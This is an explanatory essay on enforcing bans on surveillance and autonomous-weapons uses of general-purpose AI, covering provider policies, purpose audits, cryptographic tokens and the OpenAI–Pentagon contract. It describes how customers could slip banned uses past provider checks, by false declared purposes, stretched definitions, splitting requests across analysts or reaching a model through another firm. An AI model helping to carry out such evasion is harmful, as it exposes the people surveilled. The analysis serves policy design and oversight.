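# Enforcing bans on particular uses of general-purpose AI

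## Use exclusions and how a stated purpose can hide them

A general-purpose AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft letters, write software, translate text and analyse data for almost anyone. The companies that sell such systems typically set *use exclusions*, rules that each ban one named use while leaving most others open. Two prominent examples are bans on domestic mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons.

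The *provider* is the company that makes the system available. The *customer* is the organisation that contracts for it and whose staff or clients use it. Many exclusions come from the provider's *acceptable use policy*, a published list of allowed and banned uses that binds users through the terms of service or a licence. A large customer may negotiate its own wording in a contract, and legislators also write exclusions, such as the prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. A *permitted category* is a description of use that the policy, contract or law allows.

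Use exclusions are hard to enforce against customers because the same request can serve a banned or an allowed use, and often only the person asking knows which.

### What providers ban

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) reviewed 30 developers' policies line by line and found that they varied widely. Of the 127 distinct restrictions identified, Anthropic's policy contained 69, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six. Restrictions on disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but restrictions on surveillance appeared in only seven. The surveillance count is best read as a minimum, because Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording nearly matched. Bans on privacy violations, which appeared in 21 policies, could also cover some surveillance.

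The survey records developers' written policies, but outsiders knew little about how developers applied them. In a shorter post under the same title, Klyman cited a 2023 Stanford index of ten leading developers, of which three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users a justification when they did so. A published policy also might not describe a particular customer's terms. Klyman pointed out that a weapons manufacturer could negotiate a private contract while regulators and the public still believed that the published ban applied.

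The large providers have since rewritten their rules. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, users may not profile or monitor people's private information without authorisation, build facial recognition databases without consent, or identify people in real time by their biometrics in public spaces. National security, law enforcement and intelligence work needs OpenAI's prior approval, and even approved customers may not conduct mass domestic surveillance.

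Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking a person without consent by monitoring their location, communications or associations, and extends this to "analysis of previously collected data". It also bans having the model suggest whom to investigate or arrest. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter on surveillance, with a single line against tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

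All three companies can make exceptions to these rules. OpenAI grants them case by case to approved partners, and Anthropic may tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities. Google may make an exception where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A government agency is therefore bound by the exclusions in its contract, which may differ from those in the published policy.

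### Content and purpose

Klyman's survey separates restrictions on content from restrictions on types of end use. A ban on content concerns what the model produces. A sexual image of a child breaks the rule regardless of who asked for it or why, and a reviewer can tell from the image alone. Providers can train a model to refuse requests for banned content, or filter its output.

A purpose-based ban depends on what someone will do with the output. For example, Anthropic forbids users to compile dossiers on individuals "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It also says that its surveillance rules do not prohibit journalism unless the journalism serves a banned purpose. A reporter and a stalker could compile identical files on the same company director. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to consider who is asking and what happens next, or else rely on the *declared purpose*,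 which is the reason the user or customer gives, whether or not it is true.

A rule's wording does not always show whether it bans a use or a type of content. Google lists tracking people without consent among the kinds of content that users may not generate, but a table of someone's movements looks the same whether or not that person agreed to be tracked. Similarly, a tester working with a computer system owner's permission may need the same attack code that a criminal would use.

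### One request, two purposes

Suppose an intelligence agency licenses a model for foreign-intelligence analysis under a contract that excludes domestic surveillance. The agency has bought a file of location records from a data broker. Each row contains a phone's advertising identifier, a time and a pair of coordinates, but no name. An analyst asks the model to link the records to names. The model could find where each phone is overnight, treat that place as the owner's home, and match the address against a commercial people-finder database.

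This is foreign-intelligence analysis, which the contract allows, if the phones belong to officers at a foreign naval base, but it is domestic surveillance if they belong to people who attended a rally in Ohio. The instructions, method and layout of the finished table can be identical in both cases.

Real agencies hold the kind of data this hypothetical agency has. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) describes a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) disclosed that it received bulk phone location data with American and foreign records mixed together. DIA sorted out the American records itself and put them in a separate database. Such records are easy to link to names. Outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2022) cited a New York Times investigation of more than 50 billion location points from over 12 million phones,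 in which reporters started identifying people within minutes. The advisers warned that purchased data could identify everyone who attended a protest.

The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). In September, the intelligence community published its first report on its acquisition of commercial data (Sherman, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, 2026). Patel warned that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans (*AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, 2026).

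Coordinates inside the United States are useful evidence of domestic surveillance, but they don't prove it, because foreign-intelligence work also happens there. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security told the same advisers that they had used a database of academic publications to find foreign researchers in the United States with undisclosed ties to their home country's military. The model may also never receive the coordinates, because an analyst can ask it for a program that does the linking and then run the program on the agency's own computers.

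### Three forms of purpose laundering

*Purpose laundering* means presenting an excluded use under a permitted category, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In the example, this can happen by making a false statement, stretching a definition, or dividing up the work.

The simplest form is a false statement. The analyst tells the provider that the phones belong to foreign naval officers, knowing that they belong to people at the rally. The agency's files would expose the lie, but the provider usually cannot see them. An employee may also deceive the agency as well as the provider. Government officials have used intelligence data to spy on romantic partners, often enough that the practice has a nickname, LOVEINT.

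The agency can stretch a definition without lying about the facts. It admits that the phones belong to Americans but argues that linking them to names is not "surveillance", because it collected nothing and is merely analysing records it bought, which were already for sale.

That argument may be sincere. DIA made a similar one about a constitutional rule. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location records from a phone company. DIA read the decision as covering records about specific individuals, and concluded that it needed no warrant to search data bought in bulk. It explained this reading in a memo to a senator, and also disclosed that it had let analysts search the American records five times in two and a half years. This openness suggests that DIA believed it was following the rule. Mana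 Azarmi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, disagreed, telling Nextgov that the Court had not given permission by leaving a question open. Advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence listed several legal theories that might support DIA but took no position on them.

An exclusion in an AI contract is open to the same treatment, and the customer has even less guidance on what it covers. Wittes (2026) observed in *Thinking About Anthropic's Red Lines*, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law. The Pentagon wanted what amounts to an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer use the system for whatever the law allows. An exclusion that banned only unlawful surveillance would add nothing to such a clause. To have any effect, it must ban some lawful surveillance,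 and no statute defines which lawful surveillance is banned.

Informed people disagree about where to draw that line. Wittes proposed that "surveillance" should mean covertly acquiring data, not analysing data that the government already holds. Under that definition, buying the location file might break the rule, but using the model to link records to names would not. Anthropic takes the opposite position in its current policy's wording on previously collected data. OpenAI, in its principles for national security partnerships, also counts analysis as surveillance, but objects to domestic use that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". An agency that requires its analysts to get approval from lawyers, an oversight office and senior leaders before each search, as DIA did, could reply in good faith that its searches are authorised and constrained.

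A stretched definition therefore needs a different remedy from a lie. An inspector with full access to the agency's files could expose a false statement, but would find nothing false in DIA's account. In such a case, the parties need an agreed definition or someone with the authority to set one.

Dividing the work hides its purpose because no single request contains it. One analyst asks the model for code that finds where each phone spends the night. Another asks for help matching a list of addresses to property records, and a third wants two tables merged. Each request is routine office work for which the analyst could give a truthful reason, and only the combination amounts to surveillance. The provider cannot treat division as a warning sign, because large organisations split up nearly all their work this way.

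Different organisations can also hold the pieces. DIA got its location data by funding another agency that bought it. A model can also reach a user through another organisation. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, OpenAI employees disclosed that the Pentagon had used the company's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service at a time when OpenAI barred military use. Microsoft had a licence to the technology, and its service was not subject to OpenAI's policies, whether or not anyone intended to avoid the ban.

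Providers can write rules against this. OpenAI's restrictions on using its models to train competing ones apply whether a user does the work alone, for another party or through someone else, but its privacy rules don't say this. Anthropic forbids users to build or improve tools for the surveillance it bans, which would cover the analyst's code if Anthropic could tell what the code was for.

Even an honest declaration can go out of date. Suppose the agency links the phones to names for a legitimate foreign investigation and keeps the table. A year later, another office searches the table for Americans, which it can do without using the model. Advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called this risk mission creep.

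### Why a narrow ban beside a broad permission is hard to enforce

Some excluded uses look nothing like the customer's permitted work. If a school licenses a model for teaching, a request to identify the owners of ten thousand phones stands out. But the intelligence agency may do a great deal of work that closely resembles what the contract bans. Homeland Security analysts use commercial databases to resolve identities, partly to avoid mistaking an innocent person for a suspect. Other intelligence staff study how disasters and disease cause people to move, or check people seeking a security clearance. All of this work involves personal data in bulk, and some of it produces a list of names.

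A mechanism for enforcing the exclusion can make a *false permit*, which lets an excluded use through, or a *false deny*, which blocks an allowed one. Suppose that the agency sends 10,000 name-linking requests in a month and that 20 of them serve domestic surveillance. A checker that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest would produce two false permits and about 200 false denies, or about eleven wrong refusals for every correct one. These numbers are invented, and the 2 percent is optimistic because the requests are so alike. An agency whose analysts were wrongly refused that often would soon press for a looser checker or a different provider.

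Listing permitted uses that resemble the banned ones helps honest users, up to a point. Anthropic's rules on law enforcement once included exceptions for back-office tools and analytical applications. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the company removed them because they sometimes made it hard to understand which uses were permitted. Each listed exception also gives people a description they can use to pass off a banned use as an allowed one.

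The provider could instead widen the ban to cover something visible, such as any use of the model by the agency on phone location records. A filter could often recognise these records, and nobody would need to ask about purpose. But the wider ban would also stop work that protects Americans. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows collection only against foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad, and purchased location data is one way to check where a target is. An analyst may start by asking the model which phones are in the United States either to leave Americans out of a search or to find them.

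## Testing whether an exclusion can be enforced

A record of a whole job can reveal more about its purpose than a single request, which reveals almost nothing, because people pursuing a goal tend to do what helps and skip what doesn't. If an intelligence agency's analyst was supposed to be identifying officers at a foreign naval base, and the log also contains a search on a rally in Ohio, an auditor has reason to ask why the analyst ran that search.

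Computer scientists working on privacy have studied the limits of this kind of inference. Many of their examples come from hospitals, because HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets staff use patient records for treatment, billing and a few other purposes, but not to gossip about patients.

### Purpose as part of a plan

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose, even if the plan fails. For example, a doctor who orders a test that finds nothing still ordered it for treatment.

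Most people seem to judge the purpose of an action by the plan behind it rather than by its result. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) surveyed 187 people about a hospital whose policy is to share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker planned to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95 percent said that the worker had obeyed the policy. When the worker planned only to save money and the patient happened to recover, 71 percent said that the worker had broken it, and 24 percent disagreed. The questions stated the worker's plan, which may have led people to judge by it. Still, on the majority's view, a search of protesters would not become foreign-intelligence work because it happened to turn up a foreign spy.

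An auditor sees actions but not plans, so must work out what a good plan would have been. Tschantz and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of a set of states (such as "X-ray taken, problem visible"), the actions available, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. A reward function, r, scores how much each action in each state serves the purpose. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

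A strategy, σ, picks one action for every state. Its value from state q, where it picks action a, is

V(σ, q) = r(q, a) + γ × Σ P(q′ | q, a) × V(σ, q′)

A strategy's value from a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted, probability-weighted average value of the states that may follow. A strategy is optimal if no other has a higher value from any state. The purpose is represented only in the reward, r. If the auditor rewards fees instead of diagnoses, the same hospital has a different optimal strategy.

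The main example in both papers is a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a bone-testing practice that he owns. He says he needed a diagnosis, but he also earns money from the referral. In the auditor's model, the X-ray alone shows the problem 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent, the physician needs the practice's test, which works 80 percent of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12. If the X-ray showed the problem, the referral only delays the diagnosis by a step, which cuts its value from 10.8 to 9.72 with a discount factor of, say, 0.9. No optimal plan for treatment includes the referral in that case, so the auditor can conclude that it was not for treatment.

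Even with discounting, an optimal strategy can include a pointless action. Once the physician has made the diagnosis, sending the X-ray doesn't change a strategy's value in the model, so a strategy that includes it ties for best. Tschantz and colleagues therefore added a rule against redundant actions. They gave the model a "do nothing" action worth zero, and rejected any optimal strategy if another optimal strategy takes the same actions but stops sooner.

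An action can satisfy this rule without being necessary. A doctor who could consult either of two specialists doesn't need the one she picks. But if she removed that consultation from her plan and changed nothing else, she wouldn't get the diagnosis, so the consultation isn't redundant.

### What an audit can prove

The audit algorithm in the 2012 paper takes a model and a log. It computes the best value obtainable from each state, then the value of taking each logged action and acting optimally afterwards. It flags the log if the logged sequence of actions is impossible in the model, if some action was worth less than the best available, or if some action other than stopping was worth zero or less. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

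Suppose the intelligence agency may use the model only for foreign intelligence, and the analyst's task is to name the naval officers. Three queries are enough: find where the phones are at night, match those places to addresses, and look up who lives there. The auditor gives this plan a discounted value of 10. The log also contains a fourth query, which names the owners of phones at the Ohio rally.

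If the rally is irrelevant to the naval case and the query came last, the value stays at 10. The query is redundant, because an analyst working only on the naval case would have stopped after three queries. If the analyst had run it before the third query, the delay would have reduced the value to 9, again with a discount factor of 0.9. In both cases the permitted purpose can't explain the query, so the auditor has found a violation.

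Now suppose the officers had an unknown contact in Ohio who may have gone to the rally. The chance is slim, but it raises the value of the four-query plan to 10.1. The rally query is now part of the optimal plan, so the auditor cannot rule out that it served foreign intelligence, even if the analyst cared only about the protesters. The algorithm would even flag an analyst who stopped after three queries to spare the protesters' privacy, because stopping gives up 0.1. To avoid that, the auditor would have to subtract a penalty for the intrusion from the four-query plan's value, and the size of that penalty is a policy question.

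The verdict therefore depends on a 1 percent difference in an estimated number. If the agency supplies the estimate, it can usually shift the number by the tenth of a point needed to change the verdict.

The version of the algorithm that Tschantz and colleagues programmed is weaker still. It works with approximate values and a margin of error, so its upper estimate for a worthless action always stays slightly above zero. It therefore can never detect an action whose only fault is redundancy, and would miss the rally query that came last and left the value at 10.

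Although an exact audit can sometimes show that an action did not serve a particular purpose, it can hardly ever show that the action did, because another purpose may have produced the same log. If the X-ray was unclear, a physician would have sent it to the practice whether the aim was to treat the patient or to collect the fee. Tschantz and colleagues considered it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule that allows only certain purposes. They took some comfort in the fact that such a physician is at least doing the right thing, perhaps for the wrong reason. This is less comforting in the case of surveillance, because the agency ends up with a list of protesters whatever the analyst's reason was.

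What an auditor can prove also depends on how the rule names the purpose:

| Rule | The log fits no optimal plan for the named purpose | The log fits one |
|---|---|---|
| Only for foreign intelligence | Violation | Inconclusive |
| Not for domestic surveillance | Compliance | Inconclusive |

A use exclusion is a "not for" rule. An auditor can clear a customer by showing that its log doesn't fit the banned purpose, but a log that does fit doesn't prove a violation, because a permitted purpose might also explain it. To establish a violation, the auditor needs a limited list of permitted purposes and a log that none of them explains. Tschantz and colleagues advised auditors of "not for" rules to concentrate on logs that fit the banned purpose and no permitted one. That works in a hospital, where the permitted purposes are few. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the list is endless, and an auditor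 will almost always find some lawful purpose that fits the log.

### Where the inference breaks down

The auditor in these examples has a complete log. A provider usually sees only the requests that reach its model, so it has to consider every course of events that could have produced them. If any of them is consistent with the permitted purpose, the audit is inconclusive. When three analysts each send a third of the work, or one of them does a step by hand, many more innocent explanations fit what the provider sees.

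People also have several purposes at once. Tschantz and colleagues described a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington, which pays for travel. He would drive if he were going to only one city, but he can attend both events only by flying. The conference's auditor objects that he would have driven to Washington if it weren't for his job, so the flight was not only for the lecture. His employer's auditor objects that a flight to Washington doesn't help him get to New York. If the auditors instead ask whether he would have taken each flight with one of the purposes removed, both flights count as being for both purposes, and the conference seems to owe him the New York fare as well. Tschantz and colleagues did not resolve this problem.

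The same problem arises when an analyst has a naval case and a private interest in the protesters. Planners normally handle two goals by taking a weighted average of the rewards, but an auditor doesn't know the analyst's weights. Suppose the rally query adds 0.1 to the reward for the naval case and 5 to the reward for domestic monitoring. Most people would call it a domestic query. The audit would pass it, because it belongs to the optimal plan for the naval case alone and the method doesn't identify which purpose is the main one.

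Purposes that follow one another are easier to model but also easier to abuse. Yahoo promised not to contact children for marketing. Tschantz and colleagues imagined that it renamed its games site for marketing reasons and then wrote to all users, including children, so they could update their bookmarks. They counted the message as customer service because marketing played no part in the decision to send it. That seems right for a message about bookmarks. But an agency could decide, for domestic reasons, to keep a permanent index of everyone its analysts have named. By the same reasoning, every later search to keep the index accurate would count as maintenance.

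A flagged log does not prove a violation either. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, lists several possible explanations for one. The person may have had another purpose or used forbidden information, but may also have understood the situation differently from the auditor or planned badly. A trainee, for example, could run a pointless query by mistake. The log in the naval example therefore proves a violation only if the auditor's model is right and the analyst is competent.

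That paper also dealt with a use that leaves no visible action. In its example, an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, but it sees the gender whenever it looks up a visitor's record. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a neutral one scores 7 with both. If half the audience are women and half are men, a network that ignored gender would show everyone the neutral advertisement, so any other choice is suspicious.

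The network could still evade this audit. If it has two equally good neutral advertisements, it can show one to women and the other to men, and each choice passes. An auditor could catch the pattern by comparing many visitors, or prevent it, for example by making the network commit to its choice before it looks up the record. Similarly, an agency could have analysts submit their list of phones before they see any names or addresses, so nobody could pick targets by identity and invent a foreign connection afterwards.

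### Replacing a purpose with something visible

Building the model is also laborious, even for simple work. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a clinic in which a physician could treat a patient, study, or read the record of someone who might come in. The model had 64 states if the physician remembered the last two actions and 625 if the physician remembered three. A single audit with the larger model took between four and 70 minutes on a small laptop. Intelligence analysis involves far more possible actions, and nobody agrees on their value.

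The clinic model was more useful for writing a rule in advance. In a hospital where a given patient has a one in 10,000 chance of being the next to arrive, reading that patient's record beforehand serves treatment only if it helps about 9,700 times as much as studying would, and no record is that helpful. The hospital can therefore ban physicians from reading a record unless they have reason to expect the patient. A compliance officer can check this against an appointment list without having to infer the physician's motives.

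*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) defines a purpose as a fixed workflow, a set of tasks with rules about their order and who does them. In its example, a company may read a student's academic transcripts for the purpose of finding the student a job. The company's staff must interview the student first, the student must opt in, and the employee who searches for jobs must not be the one who did the interview. Software checks each task as it comes up.

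The checking takes a lot of computation. Before it allows a task, the software has to confirm that some combination of authorised staff could still finish the job, and this problem is computationally hard even when the only rule is that two tasks need different people. The method also suits only work that follows a routine. An agency could use it for part of its work, for instance by requiring a second analyst to confirm that the phones are abroad before anyone links them to names. A dishonest analyst could still go through all the steps, but would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

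Part of a policy usually can't be checked automatically. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks audit logs against privacy laws such as HIPAA. The algorithm checks conditions about timing automatically and returns those about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

### Confinement, mediation and accountability

Cryptographers face a similar problem with keys. A hospital may give an analytics firm a key so that the firm can compute infection rates, but the key decrypts every patient record. In *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) asked how much of the intended limit could be built into the key itself.

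Testing an exclusion starts with comparing the operations a mechanism permits with the intended use, meaning the operations the issuer wants to allow. The mechanism produces a false permit when it permits an operation outside the intended use, and a false deny when it blocks one within it. Both sets contain operations, not users' reasons for them, because a mechanism never detects those reasons.

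A mechanism can work as designed and still produce false permits. Suppose a software team gives its build server a key for signing one project's releases, but the key's built-in rule can check only whether a file's name starts with the project's name. Malware with the right name would then get a valid signature without anyone breaking the cryptography. Similarly, a filter that stopped every record with American coordinates would let through a list of American home addresses without coordinates.

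Mittal and Thakkar distinguished three ways to enforce a limit. *Confinement* makes an operation outside the intended use infeasible. *Mediation* relies on a trusted checker to refuse it. *Accountability* leaves it possible but makes it traceable to whoever is responsible. They designed a payment token that uses all three, for a user who wants an assistant to pay one invoice of at most $50 to one merchant this week without handing over a credential that could empty the account.

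The bank signs a token that states the merchant, the $50 limit and the dates. The assistant can pass part of the job to a subcontractor by signing a certificate with tighter terms, such as a $20 limit, and attaching a new key. The subcontractor can't restore the $50 limit without the assistant's own key or a forged signature, and forging one is computationally infeasible. This restriction on the subcontractor is an example of confinement. The merchant also checks the payment against the terms before accepting it. That check is an example of mediation, and it depends on the merchant's honesty.

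Neither of these stops someone from spending the token twice, because a merchant who keeps no records can't tell a second use from the first. Here the token relies on accountability. For each payment, the spender receives a different challenge number d and has to answer with two numbers:

r₁ = usd + a₁ and r₂ = sd + a₂

The number u identifies the withdrawal, and s, a₁ and a₂ are other secrets stored with the token. One payment leaves too many unknowns for anyone to work out u from the answers. A second payment, with challenge d′, produces a second pair of answers. Subtracting one pair from the other removes a₁ and a₂, and dividing the results gives

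(r₁ − r₁′) / (r₂ − r₂′) = us(d − d′) / s(d − d′) = u

The bank matches u to its withdrawal records and finds the account. The formal guarantee covers how often someone spends a token, not for what purpose. Mittal and Thakkar left open how to trace the misuse of a trained AI model.

AI providers mostly rely on mediation and accountability. A filter can refuse surveillance requests, but the model behind it could still carry them out, so anyone who gets past the filter has the model's full abilities. Logs of requests support accountability if someone reads them. Confinement is difficult when a system is useful because it can do almost anything. The provider or customer can more easily limit what the model is connected to, since a model can't search a database it has no connection to.

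The token also has limits that better cryptography would not remove. The same $50 payment to the same merchant can settle an invoice or be a bribe. Cryptography also cannot undo the release of patient records once the analytics firm has them in readable form, or of a program for linking phones to names once the model has written it.

### The observability test

Before anyone negotiates an exclusion, it helps to check whether the ban can be restated in terms of observable data, operations, users or deployment (where the model runs and what it is connected to). Someone other than the provider can do the observing, and on a classified network it may have to be the customer's own inspector. If the ban can be restated this way, the next step is to list the banned uses the new wording would allow and the permitted uses it would block, then decide whether those errors are tolerable. Otherwise, the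 ban depends on the customer's word.

A ban on domestic surveillance is only partly enforceable. Software could check records for coordinates in the United States and keep those records away from the model. But this rule would let through records of Americans travelling abroad, and would block analysts who want to confirm that a target is outside the country.

A rule about operations could cap the number of people analysts may identify in each investigation. A cap captures "mass" better than it captures "domestic". A checker that looks at each request separately can't enforce it, because an analyst can submit a thousand phones in batches of ten. Someone has to keep a running count across all the accounts involved. Restricting the model to named staff in foreign-intelligence offices is easy to verify through logins and reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but doesn't show what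 those people are doing.

Restricting how the model is deployed is the most promising way to enforce an exclusion. An agency that keeps its American location records in a separate database, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did, could agree never to connect the model to it. An inspector could verify this from the system's configuration without reading any queries. The rule would fail if the agency sorted the records badly or if an analyst copied some of them out. It would also block any permitted work that needs those records. If the agency insists on using the model for approved searches of American records, the parties would still have to argue about which of those searches count as surveillance.

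A ban on fully autonomous weapons is easier to enforce, because it mostly concerns how a machine is set up. These weapons are usually defined as ones that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ban can become a rule that the model may not run on a weapon, or that its output may not reach the firing system until a named operator has approved the target. Engineers can inspect the connections and test whether the weapon fires without approval, and they don't need to know why anyone built it. Rules about data help much less, since the same drone footage can guide a missile or a rescue team.

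The approval is harder to judge. An operator who accepts every target within two seconds leaves the same record of approvals as one who studies each image. An inspector could look at how long operators take and how often they refuse, but these are rough measures of attention because a slow operator may just be distracted.

The restated rule also misses weapons that the model helped to develop. A contractor can ask the model to debug software that recognises vehicles in aerial video, then install that software on a drone that attacks autonomously. The model is not on the drone, so an inspection would find no connection between them. Banning all help with such software would stop that contractor, but also people who use it to count traffic or look for stranded drivers.

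## Writing the exclusion into a contract

The wording of a ban determines what an inspector or a court could later call a breach. This matters a great deal when nobody outside the customer's organisation can see how it uses the system. The agreement between OpenAI and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) is a useful example because OpenAI published the main restrictions and lawyers criticised them in detail within days.

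In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made its own deal with the department on 27 February.

### The published terms

OpenAI's post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) contains the original terms. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". When intelligence staff handle private information, they must comply with the Fourth Amendment, several named surveillance laws and the department's own directives. The system may not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

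After protests from users and employees, OpenAI announced two more sentences of the contract on 2 March. Under the main one, "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Under the other, which is meant to remove doubt, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" monitoring, tracking or surveillance of Americans that is "deliberate", including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

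Most of the contract is still secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes records the outlet obtained by suing the government. The government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of one of them, an OpenAI contract document dated 27 February. OpenAI told the outlet that the signed agreement reflects its public red lines. Definitions and remedies elsewhere in a contract often change what a clause does, so any reading of the published sentences is provisional.

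### Restating the law or going beyond it

A ban that covers only illegal uses restricts the customer no further than the law does. It still has some value, because the provider can treat an illegal use as a breach of contract without waiting for a court case about the law itself. A drafter can check whether a ban goes further than the law by looking for one lawful use that it would stop.

The agreement's weapons clause fails that test. It stops the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, pointed out that this condition undoes the ban. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Anonymous contributors to the blog Astral Codex Ten noted in *All Lawful Use* that the department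 decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive whenever it likes. OpenAI had a better argument, independent of the clause, that its models would run only in the cloud and a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The contributors replied that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does.

The February surveillance terms also mostly restated the law. They covered only "private information", which, according to Axios' *Scoop*, would have left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers "up for grabs".

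On its natural reading, the March amendment passes the test. Agencies consider it legal to buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it, and under the amendment the limitation explicitly prohibits this. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called this a new and needed restriction that goes beyond current law, provided that the department acts in good faith. Carson co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds, though he was praising a competitor's contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, saw "a significant improvement" on surveillance. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced both comments in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

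Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon would accept this language just after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. Perhaps the department reads the words more narrowly than the public does.

### Fixing the law at signature

A clause that restates the law normally changes when the law does. OpenAI said its contract was different because it refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the current standards would still apply if those laws or policies changed. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing.

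Howard and Versweyveld argued that the published terms don't limit the contract to the laws in force when it was signed. Courts usually judge an act by the law in force when it takes place. Parties who want only the laws in force at signing to count use a *freezing clause*, found mainly in international investment agreements. The published terms contain no such clause. They give a date for Directive 3000.09, but only in a sentence describing what the directive requires.

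Howard and Versweyveld also doubted that a freezing clause would bind the US government. They cited *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce a railroad's promise of free travel for life after Congress had banned free passes. But the case supports their doubt less than they suggest, because Congress had made it illegal for the railroad to keep its promise. If Congress merely allowed agencies to analyse purchased data, an agency that had promised not to do so could still keep its promise.

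They also relied on *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished that treatment. The Court held the government liable for breaking the promise, although Congress remained free to change the law. So a contract can require the government to pay damages if the law changes, without preventing the change. But the promise has to be explicit. Justice Scalia wrote that governments do not ordinarily agree to limit their legislative powers, and that courts should read contracts with this in mind.

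Even a valid freeze preserves the gaps in today's law along with its protections, and people can still reinterpret the frozen text. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, recalled memos from 2001 in which Justice Department lawyers claimed that the government could legally conduct dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the department withdrew them. To stop a particular use, it is safer for a drafter to describe the use and ban it regardless of what the law allows.

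### What each phrase lets through

Suppose the intelligence agency with the file of phone locations had signed OpenAI's published terms, and an analyst wants the names of people who attended the rally in Ohio.

The agency's lawyers would start from "all lawful purposes", which permits anything that no other term forbids. They could argue that analysing purchased records is lawful, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers did. *All Lawful Use* warns that an AI could search a huge database of purchased messages and score each citizen for "presumed loyalty". OpenAI replied that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful use. Courts also tend to treat a specific ban as an exception to a general permission.

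OpenAI's reply works only if both sides mean the same thing by surveillance, and there is evidence that they don't. Someone on X asked Mulligan whether the Pentagon could use the system to analyse commercially available data at scale, and Mulligan answered that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* contrasts that answer with a declassified 2022 intelligence report describing the Pentagon's collection of such data.

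The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could limit the ban to domestic surveillance that is already illegal. The clause would then allow the search for names at the rally if the agency's lawyers think it legal. The phrase could also reinforce the ban. Tillipman found it unclear how the phrase affects the ban, but thought that the structure of the agreement leaves the department to interpret the laws it cites. The best evidence that the ban goes further than the law is the mention of commercially acquired information. If the clause banned only illegal surveillance, there would have been little reason to single out a practice that agencies consider legal.

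The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would allow *incidental* results, meaning information about Americans that an agency expects to pick up while looking for something else. The analyst could ask for the name behind every phone that passed a foreign consulate in Ohio on the day of the rally. If the marchers went past the consulate, the table would include them, though the agency could say it was looking for spies. Laperruque gave the real example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1 percent of them were American, the military received location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

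The qualifiers do have a legitimate purpose, because an analyst who searches a mixed file will sometimes name an American by mistake, and few agencies would sign a contract they were certain to break. But EFF, an American digital-rights group, pointed out that the government has for years defended the mass surveillance of Americans as incidental. Tillipman suggested either defining domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental results or setting procedures for handling them.

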